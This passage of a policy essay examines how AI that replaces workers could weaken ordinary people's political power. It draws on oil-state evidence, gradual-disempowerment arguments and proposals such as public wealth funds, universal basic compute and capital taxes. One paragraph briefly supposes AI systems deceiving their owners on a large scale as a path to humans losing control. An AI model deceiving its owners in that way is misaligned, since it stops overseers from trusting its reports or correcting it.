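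Even oil states differ widely in how they treat their people. Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, both autocracies that earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 in 2010, and most people remained extremely poor. Eibl and Hertog argue that Oman's rulers faced a credible threat of revolt and bought support with public services. *Position* (2026), which applies the intelligence curse to tax policy, therefore goes too far in claiming that most people in states such as Oman live in abject poverty.

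Drago and Laine don't find Oman reassuring, because a ruler who shares wealth out of fear can stop when the fear is gone. AI surveillance and armed drones could remove that fear.

### Whether oil harms democracy

Researchers disagree about whether oil harms democracy. Michael Ross (2001) found that countries that depended on oil exports tended to be less democratic. But many of them are in the Middle East and might have been autocracies anyway. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) therefore followed countries over long periods, in some cases from before they had oil, and found that oil did not make them less democratic. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross (2014) replied that foreign companies had kept most of the oil money until governments took over the industry in the 1970s. They found that oil made it harder for dictatorships to become democracies after that.

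Thad Dunning (2008) argued that oil can even help democracy in very unequal countries. A government with oil money can pay for public services without taxing the rich, who then have less to fear from poor voters. This may not apply to AI, because governments usually own the oil but companies own most AI. Voters who wanted a share of AI revenue would have to tax its owners, which would give those owners a reason to resist democracy.

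According to a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti that Drago and Laine cite, most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway, the best example, had been a stable democracy for decades when it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth over $300,000 per person. Today's rich democracies would also have strong institutions in place before AI revenue arrived. But Norway's government has always needed most of its people to work and pay taxes, so its success is weak evidence of what would happen in a country that could do without their work and taxes.

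### Gradual disempowerment

Drago and Laine mainly fear that powerful people will stop investing in everyone else. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that the powerful could eventually lose control too, even if no AI system tries to seize it. They think economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without people, which is easy to overlook because it has always been true.

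Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and most consumers get their money from work. If wages disappeared, companies would earn more by serving whoever still had money, including other AI-run businesses. Companies that kept people in charge of every decision would lose business to faster competitors.

Harmful ideologies have needed living followers, so one that ruined its followers tended to die out. AI systems could keep such an ideology going without human followers. States have also needed people, as officials and soldiers, who can refuse orders. A state run mostly by AI would face fewer refusals, and its laws might become too complex for people to follow without AI's help.

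These changes could reinforce one another. A company that profits from replacing workers can spend some of the profit lobbying for weaker rules and winning over the public, which lets it replace more workers. Attempts to help could also backfire. If the government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, this would prevent poverty, but people would depend on the state for their living while the state no longer depended on them for revenue. By Emerson's reasoning, the state would gain power over them.

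Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people live well but have less and less influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer afford land, energy or food. Relative disempowerment would be hard to notice because growth, crime figures and public services might all look better than before.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for taking uninterrupted AI progress for granted. That assumption has held up well so far, but if progress stalled for a long time, people would still be needed in many jobs.

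### Whether people would notice and change course

The main reply to Kulveit and colleagues is that people will still own the AI companies and hold public office, and will be able to find out what their AI systems are doing and change it. Shareholders today know little about their companies' daily business, yet the companies mostly serve their interests. If voters were going hungry while the economy put its resources into data centers, a politician could win an election by promising to stop it. For everyone, including the owners, to lose control, something else would have to go badly wrong, such as AI systems deceiving their owners on a large scale or gaining property rights of their own.

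Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI will work too fast, and on too large a scale, for people to supervise closely. Knowing about a problem may not be enough to fix it either. A chief executive who sees her company doing harm can close a department, but if every competitor does the same harm, she will mostly just lose customers. Politicians already tolerate bad outcomes they know about when their parties or donors have reasons to keep things as they are. Damage that builds up slowly may never be obvious enough to decide an election.

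The reply is fairly convincing as an argument that some people will stay in control, because it is hard to see how all the owners of an enormously productive economy would lose the benefits without noticing. But if owners keep control of AI that needs no workers, they may still dominate most people, even though humanity avoids what Bales calls disenfranchisement.

The argument about politicians depends on voters being able to judge what is happening. *Polarization by Design* (2025) models an elite that needs majority approval and can use AI to change people's opinions cheaply. In the model, the elite has a reason to keep the public divided, presumably because a closely divided public is easier to tip either way. Competition between two elites can reverse this incentive but doesn't always.

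### Rights that don't depend on labor

Retired people are evidence that political rights can survive without labor. They do little paid work, don't serve in the army and cost governments a great deal, yet politicians are wary of cutting pensions because so many retirees vote. But younger people expect to retire too, so retirees have allies whose work the state still needs. If the state no longer needed most people's work, those people would have fewer such allies.

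Prosperity may also protect democracy. In *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, Boix (2021) counts 69 democracies that became dictatorships between 1800 and 2007. None had an income above $10,000 per person, in 1996 dollars. He thinks elections help democracies correct themselves, because people hurt by new technology can vote for politicians who promise to help them. AI should make rich countries richer, which on this evidence would make their democracies less likely to become dictatorships.

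However, all those rich democracies also needed their workers, so their history can't separate the effect of wealth from the effect of that need. Boix himself warns that AI companies with few employees may resist paying for schools and health care, and that their owners could use their money to drown out other voters. *AI’s Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) finds that AI's demand for compute has already concentrated capital and given technology companies more reason to try to capture their regulators.

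Democracy can also erode while rulers still need labor. In 2020 the research institute V-Dem concluded that Hungary, whose income was well above Boix's threshold, was no longer a democracy. Von Knebel cites data showing that 42 countries were becoming more autocratic in 2023, before AI could replace most of their workers.

Constitutions and habit protect people as long as officials follow them. A court ruling for Anthropic against the US government has force because officials generally obey courts. If AI systems replaced many of those officials, these protections would depend largely on whom the systems obeyed. A government could build systems that refuse illegal orders more reliably than people do, but a ruler who wanted to break the law would prefer systems that didn't refuse.

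Moral conviction has helped people who had no vote. Britain's Parliament abolished slavery in most of the empire in 1833, after mass petitions from people who mostly had nothing to gain from abolition. But a large slave revolt in Jamaica had recently made slavery look dangerous to maintain, so it is hard to say what conviction would have achieved alone.

Elites may also extend or protect rights because they compete with one another. One faction may give new groups the vote to win their support. AI companies have reason to want independent courts, since a ruler who could ignore the law could take their data centers. Such courts also give other people some protection, but they can protect property well even in a country where few people vote.

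### What augmentation changes

Suppose a ruler wants to cancel elections and expects a fifth of all work to stop in protest. The government collects 90 a year in taxes on people's work and 10 from other sources. The table shows what the protest would cost the government if AI companies also paid 900 a year in taxes.

| Situation | Total revenue | Lost in the protest | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
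| No AI companies | 100 | 18 | 18% |
| AI companies pay 900 | 1,000 | 18 | 1.8% |
| The same, and augmentation doubles the value of people's work | 1,090 | 36 | 3.3% |
| The same, but AI can take over the protesters' work | 1,090 | 0 | 0% |

Augmentation doubles the work the protesters can withhold, but the government already depends on them far less because it has revenue from AI. If AI can do their work equally well, their greater ability gives them no leverage, however much it improves their lives.

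Augmentation in the security forces could make political rights less secure. An officer who can direct a thousand drones through an implant may be very hard to replace, but the ruler then needs the loyalty of far fewer people. The Intelligence Curse gives an ancient parallel. Bronze was so scarce that only a small elite could have bronze weapons, which concentrated power. Power spread once armies used iron, which was common enough to arm large numbers of ordinary men. Frontier models that need huge data centers resemble bronze, while open-weight models that run on ordinary computers are closer to iron. Von Knebel notes that cheap autonomous weapons could likewise make governments fear their citizens again, though terrorists could use them too.

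An implant might also help a ruler directly. Boix points out that dictators struggle to find out who really supports them. A device that records brain activity could one day make this easier, especially if people needed it for their jobs.

Augmented people may still have some time to bargain. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) expects people to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. As long as such teams do better than AI by itself, governments and companies will need their human members. *Position* urges governments to tax AI before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. By Acemoglu and Robinson's reasoning, such a tax will last only if people can still enforce it after their work is no longer needed, for example through votes that count or part ownership of AI.

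## Ways to give people ownership of AI, not only access

People could own part of AI through a public fund, shares in their own names, or legal title to the machines. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) orders such proposals by how much control they give people over capital in an economy where machines do most of the work. The proposals range from gifts by robot owners to everyone else, which give people the least control, to each citizen owning particular machines and a switch that can stop them.

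The table covers their proposals and adds universal basic compute and public data centers, which they don't discuss.

| Proposal | What a person holds | Can she sell it? | Who could take it away? | Does it carry a vote? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | A hope of gifts | No | The donors | No |
| Universal basic income | A claim to regular cash | The law may stop her borrowing against it | The legislature | Only her vote as a citizen |
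| Universal basic services | Free use of things like housing and health care | No | The legislature | Only her vote as a citizen |
| Sovereign wealth fund | A citizen's claim on a fund the state runs | No | The legislature | The fund may vote, but she doesn't |
| Universal basic capital | Shares of her own | Yes, unless the law forbids it | A government that seizes them | Depends on the shares |
| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Title to machines, and a switch | Depends on the law | Anyone who can disable the switch | No, but she can stop the machines |
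| Universal basic compute | A claim to some AI output | Yes, in Sam Altman's version | The provider or the government | No |
| Public data center | A chance to get computing time | No | The legislature | Only her vote as a citizen |

Under a basic income, people can influence companies only through the government's laws and taxes. A sovereign wealth fund also makes the state a shareholder, and the state keeps its stake even if a company moves abroad. Owning shares directly doesn't always give people more control than a fund would, because a fund's large block of votes can influence a company more than millions of small shareholders who don't coordinate.

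A government could instead hand out cash and let people buy shares if they want them. Trammell and Ho object mainly that people may save too little and that concentrated ownership could endanger everyone, including people who chose not to buy. Russia's experience supports the first objection. In 1992 its government gave every citizen a voucher for shares in state companies. Many people needed money and sold theirs for a few dollars, and managers and financiers ended up with much of the valuable property. A ban on sales would prevent this, but it would leave a poor person with an asset she couldn't use in an emergency.

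Trammell and Ho offer kill switches mainly to illustrate what real control would look like. In Restrepo's model, a strike does little damage once compute is abundant, because the chips keep working. Citizens with kill switches could stop the chips as well as their own work. But they could also black out a hospital, and a hacker or a rich buyer might collect enough switches to hold the economy to ransom.

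### A public wealth fund

In an April policy paper, OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund. The fund would invest in AI companies and the wider economy, according to The Decoder, and Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* notes that it would cover every citizen, including people with no investments. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes the proposal as "early and exploratory". In July, Altman was suggesting that leading AI companies give US sovereign funds 5% of their equity, according to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. The US government has already taken stakes in Intel and IBM, but Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, reported in June that no legal mechanism existed for giving the public a share of AI companies.

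Alaska and Norway both built funds from oil revenue. Alaska pays each resident a yearly cash dividend, while Norway spends the money on public services. Alaska's dividend was easy to cut. In 2016 the governor, Bill Walker, halved it to $1,022, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that residents had no automatic right to the rest. Norway's fund votes its shares, but it usually owns too little of a company to decide the outcome. It opposed Elon Musk's pay package at Tesla in 2025 with a stake of about 1%, and the package passed easily.

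The size of an AI dividend depends on four numbers:

yearly payment per adult = value of the companies × fund's stake × yearly return ÷ number of adults

Anthropic's stock market listing valued it at about $1.5 trillion, and OpenAI's latest target valuation was $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). A fund that owned 10% of each company would hold about $275 billion in stock. If it paid out all of a 5% annual return, each of the roughly 270 million American adults would get about $51 a year. Split among all the world's adults, the same money would come to a little over $2 each. For the fund to pay every American adult $10,000 a year, the two companies would have to be worth nearly 200 times as much.

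A larger stake in more companies would pay more. In June, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill for a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock. He estimates that the resulting fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay every American more than $1,000 a year, according to Newsday (2026). A fund that size could pay that much at the 5% payout in the *American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary*, but the companies would have to be worth $14 trillion in total, about five times as much as Anthropic and OpenAI combined.

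Fast-growing companies tend to reinvest their profits instead of paying dividends, so a fund might have to sell shares to pay people. If it sold 5% of its shares every year, it would have about 60% of them left after ten years, and its voting power would shrink too.

A dividend without votes gives people income but no control. A fund with non-voting shares would earn more when an AI company did well, but it couldn't stop the company from withholding its best model or lobbying against the fund. Even voting shares may not give a fund control. At Anthropic, for example, the founders' special share could outvote a fund that owned every ordinary share.

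Sanders wants the public to have control of AI companies. Under the bill described in his Senate office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a seven-member commission would use the fund's votes to block harmful decisions. The president would nominate the members from a bipartisan list and the Senate would confirm them, so citizens would control the companies only as well as they control the president and the Senate. The commission would also add to the power of a government that has already shut down a model with a single letter.

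Many people already own a little of AI through pension funds without noticing. According to Hornstein, in *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds*, some of the biggest public pension plans are about to profit from Anthropic, long before any national fund exists. Berggruen and Gardels, in *Universal Basic Capital*, would extend such ownership to everyone through individual accounts. They point to Australia, where compulsory retirement savings now exceed the country's yearly output, and to the new Trump Accounts, which put $1,000 into the stock market for each eligible American child. At a return of 7% a year, that would grow to about $3,400 by age 18. Such accounts usually hold funds, whose managers cast the shareholder votes.

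### Universal basic compute

Altman has also suggested giving people AI instead of money. Under universal basic compute, as Berggruen and Gardels describe it, everyone would get a share of a powerful model to use, sell or donate. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Theo Von, Altman imagined a world that produces 20 quintillion tokens a year. The market would distribute 12 quintillion, and 8 billion people would split the rest equally, getting a billion each. The 8 quintillion tokens they split would be about 50 times what the world's AI services were processing, according to the estimate Epoch AI used in May.

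A fixed amount of AI work would be a poor asset, because its price has been falling by a factor of about 13 each year. A fixed fraction of the world's output would hold its value better, since it would grow with the supply of chips. Either way, people who needed cash would probably sell their allotment to people and companies with more use for AI. The sellers would end up with a basic income that rises and falls with the price of tokens.

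Universal basic compute could improve a person's bargaining position if nobody could take it away. In the earlier example, the person made 10 alone and 100 with the owner's compute, and her share was 55. If her free tokens let her make 40 without the owner's consent, her share would rise to 70. But if the tokens run on the same owner's chips, and the owner can refuse her requests or substitute a weaker model, she is back to 55. Altman's proposal therefore guarantees access more than it gives ownership, unless a law also takes away the owner's right to exclude her.

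### Public and cooperative compute

A government could own the chips itself. Britain's most powerful public AI supercomputer, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips. OpenAI was using about 300 times as much computing power in December 2025. A small public machine can still help people who never use it, because researchers can publish what they make. Swiss universities trained a language model called Apertus on a public supercomputer and released its weights in 2025.

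But a citizen doesn't control a public data center just because her taxes paid for it. Officials decide who gets computing time, and a later government can sell the building.

Users can also own a utility together. Altman and Pachocki's comparison of AI with rural electricity fits this kind of ownership better than it fits their own company. In the mid-1930s only about a tenth of American farms had electricity, mainly because private utilities saw little profit in reaching them. A new federal agency lent money to farmer-owned cooperatives that gave each member one vote. Electric cooperatives still serve about 42 million Americans.

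A thousand people could rent a server that runs Kimi, an open-weight model, for about $500 each per year. They would decide together which version to run, and no AI company could close their accounts, though they would have to wait their turn at busy times. Buying the hardware would also end their dependence on the company renting out the server. Many members might not vote, though, since turnout in electric cooperatives' board elections is often below 10%.

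### Whether inequality would grow without limit

The case for spreading ownership becomes much stronger if people can no longer earn a living by working. The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel make this argument in *Capital in the 22nd Century* by revising Thomas Piketty's theory of inequality. Piketty thought capital tends to concentrate because rich people save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. They argue that as the rich accumulated capital, its returns fell and wages rose, because a third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands.

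Robots that can use the hammers would remove this limit. Extra capital would stay productive without extra workers, and nearly all income would eventually go to owners. Incomes would then be at least as unequal as wealth. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for public stock. The highest national figure on record for income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

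The gap could keep growing after that. If a rich family's fortune grows by 10% a year after spending and everyone else's savings grow by 8%, the ratio between them doubles about every 38 years. Nobody would have wages, which used to help other people catch up. The rich can also invest in promising companies before the public can. In the United States, private firms' share of corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. The main asset of many poorer households is a house, which isn't used to make robots.

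Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects that capital's share of income could rise to 60 or 70% and then stop. For labor's share to reach zero, either people would have to be worse than machines at every task, even after taking relative costs into account, or capital would have to keep earning enough to attract new investment however much of it there was. A shortage of land or energy could prevent that, and so could rapid progress, because it makes machines obsolete. If the owner of a $100,000 robot could earn 5% elsewhere, and the robot loses 10% of its value in a year, it has to earn $15,000 that year to match that return. If a better model makes it lose 40%, it has to earn $45,000.

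Albrecht's objection weakens the claim that inequality has no limit, but if capital took 70% of income, most people would still lose a lot of bargaining power. Inequality may matter little for comfort if even the poorest live very well, but wealth also buys influence, and Trammell and Patel want to keep both power and income widely spread. Their forecast assumes that courts will keep protecting the same families' property for generations while nearly everything else about the economy changes.

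They are more hopeful about democracy than Drago and Laine. People can have power because they are needed for production or because they can destroy things, and AI may give more people the ability to destroy. Destructive power is an alarming basis for political rights, though a kill switch on one's own machine would at least be more selective than a virus.

### Taxes on AI capital and tokens

Trammell and Patel propose a steep, progressive and preferably global tax on capital. If only one country raised its tax, investors would build their next robot factories in a country with lower taxes. The low-tax country would have twice as much capital after about a decade if the return were 5% a year, and within a year if it were 100%.

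Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, would start with a tax on consumption. As long as people still do most of the consuming, this would tax spending from both wages and shares without discouraging investment. But an owner who reinvests all her profits would pay nothing. Trammell and Patel point out that even if the revenue from a flat consumption tax were shared equally, ownership could still become completely concentrated. The tax could therefore pay for a good basic income while leaving control of AI with a few people.

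Korinek and Lockwood would tax AI capital directly only at a later stage, when AI systems use a growing share of resources for their own purposes. They compare this to harvesting a forest that is still growing. In their simplest model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4% a year. If the AI systems' capital grew from 100 units to 120 in a year, the tax would take 4.8 and leave 115.2 to grow. With different assumptions about how willing people are to wait, the best rate is about 11%, which would raise 13.2 in the first year. The 4% rate leaves more capital to grow, so it raises more from the fifteenth year on.

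They also suggest that governments buy stakes in AI companies early, as a kind of insurance. The shares would gain the most value if AI replaced workers, which is also when wage taxes would bring in less.

*Token Taxes* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a surcharge on AI use at the point of sale. A Kenyan company that used an American model would pay the tax in Kenya, so countries without data centers would get revenue too. Auditors would first check token counts from outside, and could later inspect the provider's systems. If AI developers had sales of $1 trillion a year, a 10% surcharge would raise about $17 per adult worldwide.

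Korinek and Lockwood support token taxes on consumers but would exempt businesses, because taxing the AI that a company uses to make something discourages production. That exemption would remove a large part of the revenue. Companies that run models for themselves also make no sale that could be taxed. A laboratory that kept its best model for internal research would pay no token tax on it, however much power the laboratory gained from it.

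### Whether any of this needs an implant

People don't need a brain implant to benefit from any of these proposals. A fund can pay anyone with a bank account, and members of a compute cooperative can use its computers with a keyboard.

Mass implantation might still help politically. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) puts ChatGPT's users at 1 billion, and they have not organized to demand shares in the company, probably because each has little at stake and can go elsewhere. Implant users would have far more to lose, because they would depend on the same few suppliers, and a price rise or a shutdown could take away abilities they regard as part of themselves. Mancur Olson argued that small groups with a lot at stake organize more easily than large groups in which each person has little to gain. Implant users could also pool their neural data, and politicians would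 find it hard to defend a company that had disabled an implant someone needed to speak.

The best precedent for an implant users' cooperative is the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation, an American patients' charity. It put about $150 million into a company's search for drugs in return for royalties, which it sold for $3.3 billion in 2014. But its example also shows that ownership doesn't always bring control. The first drug cost around $300,000 a year per patient, and the foundation couldn't set the price despite its royalties.

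If a million implant users each contributed $1,000, they would have $1 billion, nearly as much as Neuralink has raised in total. They could become major investors in an implant maker, and might insist on voting shares and a copy of the decoder. That would strengthen their bargaining position, because they would depend less on the maker's consent. But they would still have to rent the AI, because $1 billion would buy less than 0.1% of Anthropic.

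They would probably also bargain for their own benefit, as Samsung's chip workers did. Guaranteed repairs and lower prices would matter more to most of them than a dividend for people without implants. Their threat to leave would be weak too, because leaving would mean giving up the abilities they were trying to protect.

If nearly everyone had an implant, the users' movement would be as large as the electorate, but it would have no more votes than before. Voters can already create a public fund or pay for a public data center. Their votes may also have more influence now than they would once brain implants were common, because governments still need most people's work and taxes.
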